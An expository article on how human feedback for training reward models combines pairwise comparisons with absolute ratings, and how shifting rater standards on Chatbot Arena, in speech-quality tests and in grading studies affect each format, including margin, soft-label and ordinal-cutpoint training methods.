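# Feedback formats that combine comparisons with absolute judgments, and how they hold up when raters' standards move

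## What do comparisons leave out, and what does a moving standard do to ratings?

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots rely on human judgment to tell good outputs from bad ones, because nobody has a formula for "helpful" that they could optimize instead. Training on large bodies of text teaches a language model to write fluently, but its answers may still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. In the usual approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters judge a sample of outputs, and the developer trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to score outputs as the raters would. The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. Public leaderboards also use these kinds of human judgments, as do companies deciding whether a new release is an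 improvement.

Most of this feedback consists of *pairwise comparisons*, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. In an *absolute judgment*, the rater judges one output against a standard, for example by giving it four stars out of five. An absolute judgment with only two possible values, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, is called *unary feedback*.

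Raters often find comparing easier than scoring. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that someone unsure whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still confidently pick the more accurate of two responses. A harsh rater is harsh on both responses, so the harshness need not affect the choice. But the choice doesn't show whether the preferred response was good.

### The missing zero point

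The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a *latent quality*, written q: the unobserved value of the output, as raters perceive it, that their judgments reflect. The chance that one output beats another then depends only on the difference between their qualities:

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

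The function σ turns any number into a probability. Outputs of equal quality each win half the time, and a large lead makes a win nearly certain. For example, if three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have qualities 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, then B leads A by 1 and beats it with probability σ(1), or 73%. C also beats B 73% of the time, and it beats A 88% of the time. To train a reward model, developers work backwards and look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

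Adding 100 to all three qualities leaves B's lead over A at 101.5 − 100.5 = 1, so B still wins 73% of the time. Subtracting 3 instead makes all three scores negative, with the same result. Zhao proves more generally that if c(x) depends only on the prompt x, adding it to the score of every response to that prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, because it cancels out of each difference. More data doesn't help, because even a million comparisons among A, B and C would fit the scores 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 exactly as well as −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5.

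Psychologists noticed this problem long before it came up with chatbots. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Bockenholt, 2004) describes it as the one problem that all comparative methods share. A comparison can show that one item does better than another, but not whether either is attractive.

### Three kinds of absolute information

Some uses of a reward model don't need the information that comparisons leave out. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a model used to find the best response only has to rank the candidates correctly, so any scores that preserve the order will do. That is correct when the system must give one of several answers to a single prompt. Other decisions need three further kinds of information.

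The *zero point* is the point on the quality scale that separates acceptable from unacceptable, or some other fixed origin. A developer needs it whenever the system can choose not to answer. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot drafts N responses and sends the one that the reward model scores highest. If all N are poor, the user gets the least bad of them. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that such failures more than doubled as N grew from 1 to 32. They let raters reject every candidate and fixed the score of rejection at zero, so that a positive score means "acceptable for this prompt". A customer-service bot can then pass a query to a human when none of its responses is acceptable. In a test on film-review sentiment, the method, when tuned for caution, let unacceptable answers through 70% less often than ordinary best-of-N.

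The *unit* is the size of one step on the scale. Developers need it to measure how much better one output is than another, so that they can weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two candidate models. One wins on two prompts out of three, with small improvements worth 0.2 each. The other wins only once, but that win removes a dangerous error from medical advice and is worth 100. Counting wins favors the first model, although the second is better overall. They also prove that no training method that relies only on better-or-worse choices can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

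Bradley–Terry scores have a unit, the logit. When two outputs are one logit apart, the better one wins 73% of the time. But Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, notes that the scaling behind this unit is arbitrary, and it measures how reliably raters agree that one output is better, not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of an obvious spelling mistake. Nearly everyone will prefer the version without it, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns both differences about the same size. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, which isn't enough to give a win rate for that pair.

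*Comparability across prompts* means that a score of 2 stands for the same quality whichever prompt the response answers. It matters when someone pools responses to different prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large collection as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how the constant c(x) affects that selection. They used six existing reward models and HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of four responses to each prompt from 0 to 4. From each response's score they subtracted the average score that the same model gave to other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it changed 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Selecting by the original scores had beaten random selection by only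 0.37 to 0.50 points, so the worst-affected model lost most of its advantage over random selection.

Three of those six models had learned from pairwise preferences, and their scores still held useful information across prompts. Bradley–Terry training doesn't enforce this, so it presumably happens because one network scores every prompt and carries over what it has learned. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match each prompt's average rating as well as the differences within it. The larger one selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by an otherwise identical model without the average-rating target, though the model without it was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%).

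Raters could compare responses to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues suggest. This would put responses to all prompts on a common scale, but it would not fix the scale's zero point, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. The comparisons therefore could not determine which outputs are good enough.

### Three ways a standard can move

Ratings seem to fill the gap, since "acceptable" is a statement about a zero point. The trouble is that the zero point belongs to the rater. Call it the *acceptance threshold*, r: the latent quality an output must reach before the rater calls it acceptable. With the same logistic curve as before, the chance that a rater approves of B is

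P(approve B) = σ(q_B − r)

Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, explained the resemblance to Bradley–Terry. He showed that a person who responds to a single item is in effect comparing it with a position of their own, and that the same equation describes this task and the comparison of two items. Approval rates therefore reveal only q − r, the distance between the output and the rater's threshold, and they change if r changes. The threshold does seem to move. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena.

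Standards can move in three ways, which have different effects.

A *shift* moves all of a rater's absolute judgments up or down together, because every threshold the rater uses has moved by the same amount. Shifts cancel in a comparison. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both handwriting samples being compared. Andrich modeled the mood as a quantity subtracted from the perceived value of each item, which cancels when one item's value is subtracted from the other's. Bramley writes that when examiners compare exam scripts, it matters only which script they think is better, not how good they think the scripts are.

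A *stretch* changes how large a difference in quality raters need before they use the next category. Suppose raters call an output acceptable above 1.0 and excellent above 2.0, and later keep the first boundary but move the second to 3.0. The share who approve of B, which has a quality of 1.5, stays at 62%, but the share who call C excellent, with a quality of 2.5, drops from 62% to 38%. Simply choosing between B and C involves neither boundary, so a stretch doesn't change that choice either. But a question such as "is C slightly better or much better?" has its own categories, and a stretch can move the boundary between them.

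A *change of criteria* alters what raters count as quality, so it changes q by different amounts for different outputs and does not cancel in a comparison. Suppose B's 1.5 consisted of 0.3 for accuracy and 1.2 for thoroughness, while all of A's 0.5 came from accuracy. If raters stop caring about thoroughness, B falls to 0.3 and now beats A only 45% of the time. The preference has reversed, so comparisons from before and after the change contradict each other.

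Health researchers draw nearly the same distinctions under the name "response shift", because patients' idea of good health changes during an illness. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a puzzle in education research. After a program meant to reduce dogmatism, participants rated themselves as *more* dogmatic, though in interviews they considered the program beneficial. Howard and colleagues proposed in 1979 that the participants' internal standard for dogmatism had changed. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) uses a typology in which uniform recalibration corresponds to a shift and non-uniform recalibration roughly to a stretch. Reprioritization and reconceptualization, in which patients weigh the parts of health differently or redefine it, are changes of criteria. In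 the studies that paper reviewed, recalibration was usually the larger effect. If AI raters resemble patients in this respect, which is a guess, comparisons would avoid the larger part of the problem but would still be affected by changes of criteria.

### One threshold, two periods

Responses A, B and C from the earlier example have qualities 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If the acceptance threshold rises from 1.0 to 2.0 while the responses stay the same, the change is a pure shift.

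| Judgment | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 73% | 73% |
| C beats B | 73% | 73% |
| Raters approve of A | 38% | 18% |
| Raters approve of B | 62% | 38% |
| Raters approve of C | 82% | 62% |

A developer who watched only the approval figures would conclude that B had become worse. A real decline in B, from 1.5 to 0.5 with the threshold still at 1.0, would produce the same 38%. Comparing B with A distinguishes the two cases, as long as A has not changed, because after a real decline B would beat A 50% of the time instead of 73%.

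Mixing old labels with new ones causes an error that is harder to notice. If raters labeled A in the first period and B in the second, both have an approval rate of 38%, and a reward model trained on the pooled labels would learn that they are equally good. The labels are sound within either period, where the log-odds of approval for A and B differ by 1.0, the same gap that comparisons give.

The comparison data show the same 73% in both periods, even though raters accept B more often than not in the first and reject it more often than not in the second. A developer deciding whether to ship B would want to know whether raters mostly accept it.

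A *hybrid format* collects both relative and absolute information from raters. With a preference strength scale, the rater compares two outputs and says how much better the winner is. In best-worst scaling, the rater picks the best and worst outputs from a small set. With desirable-or-undesirable labels, the rater judges each output separately, yes or no, and a training method then compares the output with a baseline. In another design, raters compare every new output with the same *reference response*, a fixed output that serves as the scale's zero point. A rubric can also include *exemplars*, stored example outputs that show raters what a given score means.

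## Do raters' standards move, and do comparisons hold steady when they do?

To detect a change in raters' standards, researchers need people to judge the same thing for months without knowing what it is. Chatbot Arena produced such a record by accident. A visitor to the site writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS, the research organization that then ran the site, published a log of the votes. Many of the models in the log never changed, because they were either dated versions from a vendor, such as gpt-4-0613, or fixed sets of weights that a developer had released.

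Chen and colleagues analyzed the votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They excluded 23 models whose names could refer to a changing system, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs drawn from 106 unchanged models.

### What a "both are bad" vote records

Three of the four buttons compare the answers. The fourth is an absolute judgment of both answers at once. In Chen and colleagues' model of a vote, the voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and rejects both when

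max(q_a, q_b) < r

In the model, which leaves out ties, a voter chooses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below the voter's acceptance threshold, and otherwise picks the better answer. A higher threshold therefore produces more "both are bad" votes. So does anything that makes both answers seem worse to the voter, such as harder prompts or closer reading that reveals more flaws. Chen and colleagues also count closer reading as a rise in standards, because it is a change in the voter, but they admit that they can't tell it apart from a higher threshold using the votes.

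What should happen to the comparisons when r rises? One simple way to work it out is to treat rejection as a third option with quality r, and to assume that voters choose each option in proportion to e raised to its quality:

P(both are bad) = e^r / (e^r + e^(q_A) + e^(q_B))

With only one answer on offer, this rule gives the approval formula from before, and without the option to reject it gives Bradley–Terry. For responses A and B from the earlier example, with qualities 0.5 and 1.5, it predicts these votes (rounded):

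| Vote | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 31% | 55% |
| A is better | 19% | 12% |
| B is better | 51% | 33% |
| B's share of the votes that pick a winner | 73% | 73% |

The example assumes that rejections take votes from A and B in proportion, so B's share of the *decisive* votes, those that pick a winner, stays at 73%. If the votes that became rejections instead came mostly from hard prompts, where voters had been close to guessing, B's share would rise even though neither model had changed. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that a higher threshold leaves the stronger model's share unchanged only if the comparisons that drop out resemble those that remain.

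### Same models, harsher votes

The pairs of models on the site changed over time, so average votes from different months aren't comparable. The analysis therefore compares each pair only with itself. A regression gives every pair its own baseline, which accounts for how good its two models are, and estimates one monthly trend shared by all pairs. The share of "both are bad" votes rises by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. For 2024 alone, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the rise is 1.91 points a month.

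The same pattern appears without a regression in fourteen pairs that each received at least fifty votes between May and October 2023 and at least fifty more between February and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, although the later votes came only 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average. Under the three-option rule above, a threshold rise of 0.5, half the step in the table, would produce roughly this increase.

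This does not show in the site's overall figures. Models improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that one drawn from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 votes. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often, in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so the improvement was not visible in the rejection rate alone.

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while ties stayed level. When voters did pick a winner between models of clearly different strength, they chose the stronger one 66.7% of the time. That share had no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month). Over the 7.4 months of that year in the data, "both are bad" rose by about 14 points, while the 95% interval for the total change in how often voters chose the stronger model runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points.

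The stronger model's share was less steady before December 2023. It fell during 2023, at its lowest to 9.4 points below its May level, then stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level from December onward. The site had few votes and a small set of early models before December, so the fall may mean little, but it isn't evidence of stability either. The case for steady comparisons therefore rests on the nine months from December 2023, while the case for rising standards rests on the whole period. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a pooled share can hide changes in individual pairs that cancel out.

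### Did the voters change, or something else?

If people had started to ask harder questions, unchanged models would have given worse answers. The log contains no prompt text, but LMSYS used a single language model to label every prompt for seven kinds of difficulty, so a label from 2023 means the same as one from 2024. Controlling for those labels, and for language, code and mathematics, barely lowered the slope, to 1.63. Among easy English prompts with no follow-up, it was 1.30. The best check would hold the prompts themselves fixed. The log flags some prompts that recur very often. Their slope was 1.61, but the standard error of 0.96 is too large to support a conclusion.

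A vendor can also run an unchanged model with a new hidden instruction or a tighter length limit. Such changes tend to alter answer length, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on models whose answers had kept a stable length, and found a slope of 1.16. Arena's programmers also edited the voting page 56 times in the period. The slope was 1.03 when the analysis looked only at trends between consecutive edits.

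The rise held up in every check and was statistically significant in 27 of the 28 versions of the analysis. But several of the strictest versions gave estimates closer to 1 point a month than to 1.71. Those versions cover different models and periods, so the lower estimates don't prove that something other than voters caused part of the rise. They do make 1.71 a poor estimate for other platforms.

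Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher than earlier ones. LMSYS recognized returning voters by their network address. Among the 24,508 addresses that voted over a span of at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes from the same address rose by 1.90 percentage points a month, after adjusting for which pairs of models it judged. A stricter comparison, limited to the same address judging the same pair more than a month apart, gave 2.30 points, but it rests on only 1,292 addresses. Among newcomers, the chance that a first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived, so people seem to have brought higher standards with them from elsewhere.

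Several people in a household or office may share an address, and people who joined later may have differed from those who joined earlier. All of them were volunteers interested in comparing chatbots. The log also doesn't record which other AI systems they had used, so the obvious explanation, that using good models made people less satisfied with mediocre ones, remains a hypothesis. The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of .99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data just as well.

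### Removing the drift with unchanged models

If votes on every model become harsher by the same amount, researchers can estimate that change from some models and use it to correct the votes on others. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 unchanged models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they used only the pairs that didn't include it to estimate how much harsher votes were in each month. They then subtracted those amounts from the votes on the model's own pairs and measured any remaining trend.

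Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in "both are bad", and the average trend was +1.40 points a month. A company monitoring only one of those 17 models would have concluded that it was getting worse. After the correction, the average trend was +0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

The result means that most of the drift was common to all the models, as it would be if voters' standards had shifted. But harder prompts could also have caused it, because they would have lowered every model's scores. The subtraction corrects for either cause, so the distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a product has declined.

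Subtracting percentage points has a technical weakness, because the same shift in the threshold changes approval by different amounts at different levels of quality. When the threshold in the earlier example rises from 1.0 to 2.0, approval of B falls by 24 points and approval of C by 20, but an output with quality 6 would lose only about one point, from 99% to 98%. A correction estimated on middling models would therefore overcorrect an excellent one. Statistical models that estimate comparisons and thresholds jointly avoid this by expressing the shift on the quality scale.

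Unchanged models also keep receiving new prompts, so Chen and colleagues suggest using stored prompts with stored answers as a stricter yardstick. They suggest asking every voter two separate questions as well: which answer is better, and whether each is acceptable. Arena's four buttons force voters to give up one judgment to express the other. Chen and colleagues also warn against discarding the uncorrected figures. If users really need more than they did a year ago, a falling approval rate correctly reflects how satisfied they are.

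Randomizing the order of items is an easier protection when the aim is only to compare groups of outputs. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, contains a small example. One of its two annotators called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the jump affected every group of papers alike, so it distorted the differences between groups less than the rates themselves. If the annotator had labeled the old papers on one day and the new ones on the other, the jump would have looked like a difference between the papers.

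### Two theories of why standards move

According to psychologist Harry Helson's *adaptation-level theory*, people judge an item by its distance from an internal reference point. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* describes that reference point as the average of the items in the context. If better items raise the average by one unit, the theory predicts that every item will look one unit worse than before.

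Chen and colleagues use it to explain the Arena results. In one of their tests, voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on their next vote. This fits the explanation well, because a reference point that pools months of experience would hardly move after one more encounter.

*Range-frequency theory* grew up as a rival account. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, gives it as a formula for the judgment J of an item:

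J = w·R + (1 − w)·F

R is the item's position in the context's range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. F is the proportion of items that rank below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts compared with the rank. A final step converts the result to whatever rating scale people are using.

In one of Parducci's experiments, participants turned over cards to win small sums and rated how satisfying each win was, from 1 to 7. Two groups won the same amount on average, 14 cents. One group's prizes ranged from 1 to 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range, and the other's ranged from 7 to 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. The first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With w set to 0.5, the formula predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

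Parducci then worked out what would happen if the experimenter tried to please the first group by replacing half of the 21-cent prizes with 30-cent ones. A 21-cent prize had an R of 1 when it was the best available, but in the new range its R is 20/29, or 0.69. The predicted average rating falls from 4.5 to 4.0, even though the participants win more money.

The drop varies by prize, though. The range value of 21 cents falls by 0.31 and that of 11 cents by 0.16, while that of 1 cent, still the worst prize, doesn't change. A new top item stretches the range, so a given difference between prizes takes up less of the scale. Subtracting one number from every rating can't undo that.

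Raters may also fix their categories very early. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, asked 27 people to sort thirty numbers, shown one at a time, into five categories. Each category's average was much the same after five numbers as after all thirty. Participants could see a running average for every category, which raters of AI outputs can't, so those raters may not settle on their categories as quickly. If they do, the first few outputs in a batch will strongly influence what they count as "good" in the rest.

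### Listeners who hear only good voices

Speech researchers have repeatedly run into this stretch. In their standard test, listeners hear recordings one at a time and rate each from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The average is the *Mean Opinion Score*, which papers often report as though it were a fixed property of the system.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from an earlier test in which listeners had rated 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems from over a decade of research but also some natural speech. They repeatedly kept the better-scoring half, producing sets of 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources. New listeners then each rated recordings from one of these sets. Each recording was the same as in the earlier test, and only the other recordings presented with it had changed.

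None of the top 11 had received a rating of 1 in the original test, but when listeners heard only those 11, many recordings got a 1. The worst of the group lost 1.28 points on the five-point scale. The best hardly changed, and one source, professional audiobook speech by a human reader, gained 0.15. Range-frequency theory predicts this pattern of large losses at the bottom and small changes at the top when the poor systems are removed.

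Listeners still took some account of absolute quality. They stretched the scale to fit what they heard, but even in the smallest set they gave high ratings more often than low ones. Cooper and Yamagishi quote the name "rubber ruler" for this stretching, and note that it can also occur in audio tests with built-in anchor recordings.

Adding better systems has a similar effect to removing worse ones. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate representative entries from a 2013 speech synthesis competition alongside four modern systems. The old entries scored a point lower than in 2013. In four later experiments, summarized in ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, the same researchers found that the presence of either worse or better systems affects scores.

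This can make a fixed system appear to decline over the years. Cooper and Yamagishi point to Tacotron 2, a speech synthesizer. Its developers reported a score of 4.53 in 2018, and later papers reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The three tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a decline if each test compared the system with stronger competitors than the last.

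Cooper and Yamagishi report that the old systems kept their order in the 2013 replication, although one difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant. In their own experiment, the order of the top 11 systems changed a good deal, and its rank correlation with the original order was only 0.31 in the smallest set. This is weak evidence against relative judgments, because the original test had found significant differences in only two of the 55 possible pairs, and both pairs kept their order. Most of the original ranking was close to random. When listeners had only 11 systems to rate, they spread their ratings out, and the test found significant differences in 25 pairs.

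All these rankings came from ratings, since nobody in these experiments was asked which of two recordings was better. Cooper and Yamagishi left that test for later. Context may also affect relative judgments, at least judgments of *how different* two things are. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people judged the similarity of colors without naming any categories. The perceived distances changed when 90% of the colors, rather than half, came from one category. That needn't change which of two outputs a rater prefers, but it could affect formats that ask how strong the preference is.

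### Standards can also loosen

On Arena and in the speech tests, scores for fixed outputs mostly fell. Chen and colleagues cite an opposite case, an online labor market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) looked for drift in how scientists judge research ideas. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven ideas in their own field from 0 to 10. An AI system generated six of them. The seventh was a control, a human idea from a recently published paper, repeated in the second round without warning. Between rounds, the experimenters tuned the part of the system that selects ideas to the first set of ratings and had it select again from the same pool of 100 candidates.

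After the tuning, the newly chosen AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the score of the control idea, which hadn't changed, rose by 0.44. When the experimenters subtracted each scientist's change on the control from that scientist's change on the AI ideas, the gain became a loss of 0.156 points.

The control was well worth including, since most studies of this kind would have stopped at +0.29. But the study doesn't firmly show that the gain vanished. The rise in the control idea's rating was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), and the interval for the corrected gain, −0.77 to 0.45, includes both zero and the original 0.29. A single control per person is a noisy measure. One scientist's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could confidently call the change real, and subtracting such a rating adds its noise to the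 result. Arena's correction, by contrast, could draw on hundreds of thousands of votes. Zhang and colleagues also can't rule out that people like an idea better the second time they read it, in which case the control would overstate how much the scientists' standards had loosened.

They also estimated how much originality, clarity, feasibility and five other qualities counted toward each scientist's overall rating, and found no significant change in these weights between the rounds. So a change in the scientists' idea of what makes research good doesn't seem to explain what shifted over those few weeks.

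### When raters change their minds about what counts

Some raters change their standards as they grade, sometimes within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs with thumbs up or thumbs down. The model's task was to pull up to three well-known names out of a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to keep revising those criteria. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*.

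The drift took two forms. Sometimes a new kind of bad output made people add a criterion, and at other times they reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants began by requiring every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, and marked an output as bad if a single item broke this rule. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that *most* items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into the plain name "Nike", and had to decide whether to allow that. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. One practitioner twice gave a thumbs down to an output just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so the labels hid part of the drift.

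The study was small, with nine experienced developers and sessions of about an hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the developers' criteria would have settled with more time, because the developers were adapting them to the behavior of this particular model, and a different model would fail in different ways. They compare this to a court, where judges keep having to refine what a rule means as new cases come up.

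Comparisons don't protect against this change in standards. Suppose one output lists Nike, Serena Williams and "sneakers", and another lists only Nike. The first output breaks the strict rule, so a rater would probably choose the second. Both outputs pass the relaxed rule, and the first is more complete, so the same rater would probably choose the first. Shankar and colleagues collected no comparisons, so this reversal is an inference from what their participants said, but it follows from the rules themselves. A reward model trained on both choices would score the two outputs about equally, even though the rater preferred one of them each time.

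Stored outputs can at least reveal the problem. If raters judge the same pair of responses every month, a lasting change in which one they prefer suggests something other than a shift, and a change of criteria is one of the most likely causes. The early fall in the stronger model's share on Arena is the kind of change to look for, but there are too few votes from 2023 to tell what caused it.

Developers can't use stored outputs to correct for changed criteria as they can for a shift, because the new criteria raise the ratings of some outputs and lower those of others, so there is no single amount to subtract. The stored pair shows how raters now judge those two responses, but it is little help in predicting how they would judge a third with different strengths. A developer who finds that criteria have changed has to collect new judgments and decide which of the old ones still count.

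## What does asking "how much better?" add to a comparison?

A vote for the better of two outputs looks the same in the data whether the winner was far better or barely better. A *preference strength scale* records the difference by having raters also say how much better the winner was. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot of that name, describes a typical version. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and then rated their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better", which also covered "unsure". Other scales combine the two steps into one choice among seven labels, from "A is much better" through "about the same" to "B is much better".

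Annotators' answers about how much better a response is carry information. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the annotators' favorite in 81% of the held-out helpfulness pairs where they had called it significantly better, but in only 55%, barely above chance, of those where they had called it negligibly better. Even so, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to discard the strength of the preference and train only on which response won.

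### Margins and soft labels

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training minimizes −log σ(lead), where the lead is the winner's score minus the loser's. Meta's researchers subtracted a *margin*, m, which was larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(lead − m)

Suppose the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's. Without a margin, σ(1) is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 3, σ(1 − 3) is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the two scores much further apart.

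Meta tried two sets of margins for the four labels, one from 1 down to 0 and the other from 3 to 0. Neither made much difference to accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs, which was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on nearly equal pairs. They also pushed the scores toward two extremes, which can disrupt the reinforcement learning that follows. Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models because, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports, the benefit shrank as the data grew.

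Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turned each label into a probability instead. If Z is the probability that response A is better than response B, and the lead is A's score minus B's, then

loss = −Z log σ(lead) − (1 − Z) log σ(−lead)

This is called a *soft label*. For "slightly better", Z might be 0.75. The loss is then lowest when σ(lead) equals 0.75, which gives the model a target lead of about 1.1. A plain choice gives no such target, because it corresponds to Z = 1, for which a larger lead always lowers the loss.

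Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest basing the 0.75 on a definition, by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer this response. That gives the words a definite meaning, but the labels then measure agreement, so the scale has the same weakness as Bradley–Terry scores in Whitfill and Slocum's spelling-mistake example.

The method also assumes that annotators' labels average out to the true share of people who prefer A. Suppose that share is 80%, and annotators can answer "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0). If 60% of them say "better" and 40% say "same", the average is 0.8, which matches the true share. Now suppose they become more reluctant to say "better", so that only 20% do and the rest say "same". The average falls to 0.6, and the reward model learns that only 60% of people prefer A, although nobody has changed their mind about which response is better.

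Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators. A large reward model estimated how many people would prefer each response, and a program drew labels whose average matched the estimate. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the smaller of the two models they trained scored 76.7% after learning from plain choices, 80.2% with three possible labels and 81.0% with five. On held-out pairs from the training collection, five labels beat plain choices by less than half a point. Because the program drew the labels to satisfy the assumption, these results show how much strength labels would help if people gave unbiased ones.

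### Learned cutpoints

Margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 space the labels equally, but annotators may not. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object to all such hand-set numbers, including soft-label probabilities that developers pick by intuition and the weights that NVIDIA's researchers used with HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset with both preference strengths and ratings. Those weights made a strong preference count up to three times as much as a weak one. None of these methods models how a person chooses a label, so the data can't correct a bad guess, and developers have to retune the numbers whenever the labels change.

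Their alternative is *ordinal regression*, a long-established statistical method for ordered categories. Let d = q_A − q_B be the difference in quality between two responses, and number the labels from 1 ("B is much better") to n ("A is much better"). *Cutpoints*, written c_1 < c_2 < … < c_(n−1), divide the possible differences into n intervals, one for each label. The probability of label k is

P(label k) = σ(c_k − d) − σ(c_(k−1) − d), with c_0 = −∞ and c_n = +∞

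The first term is the chance that the rater gives label k or a lower one, and the second subtracts the chance of a lower one. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the label the rater gave. With two labels and a cutpoint at zero, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

Training adjusts the quality scores and the cutpoints together, so nobody has to choose a margin. If annotators say "much better" only when the gap is very large, the cutpoint for that label moves outward. In the symmetric version of the method, the cutpoints for preferring A mirror those for preferring B.

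Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three open language models on two datasets with seven strength labels, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and scored them on two benchmarks. The symmetric version beat all three hand-set methods in seven of the twelve resulting comparisons. Its biggest win over the best hand-set method was 4.1 points and its biggest loss was 3.9, both on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2. Each setting used the same single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The results support using learned cutpoints by default, but they don't show that learned cutpoints reliably improve accuracy.

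The method is clearly better than the hand-set methods at predicting the strength labels. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one step 73% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also froze reward models trained with the hand-set methods and fitted cutpoints to their scores. The best of these predicted the exact label 16% of the time and came within one step 49% of the time. The cutpoints apparently have to be present during training, when the scores can still adapt to them.

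They also report that, compared with plain Bradley–Terry training, the method reduced the number of wrongly ordered RewardBench pairs from 433 to 282. Among wrongly ordered pairs, the average margin by which the worse response outscored the better one fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in the number of errors is easier to interpret than the drop in margin, because the two models' scores needn't be on the same scale.

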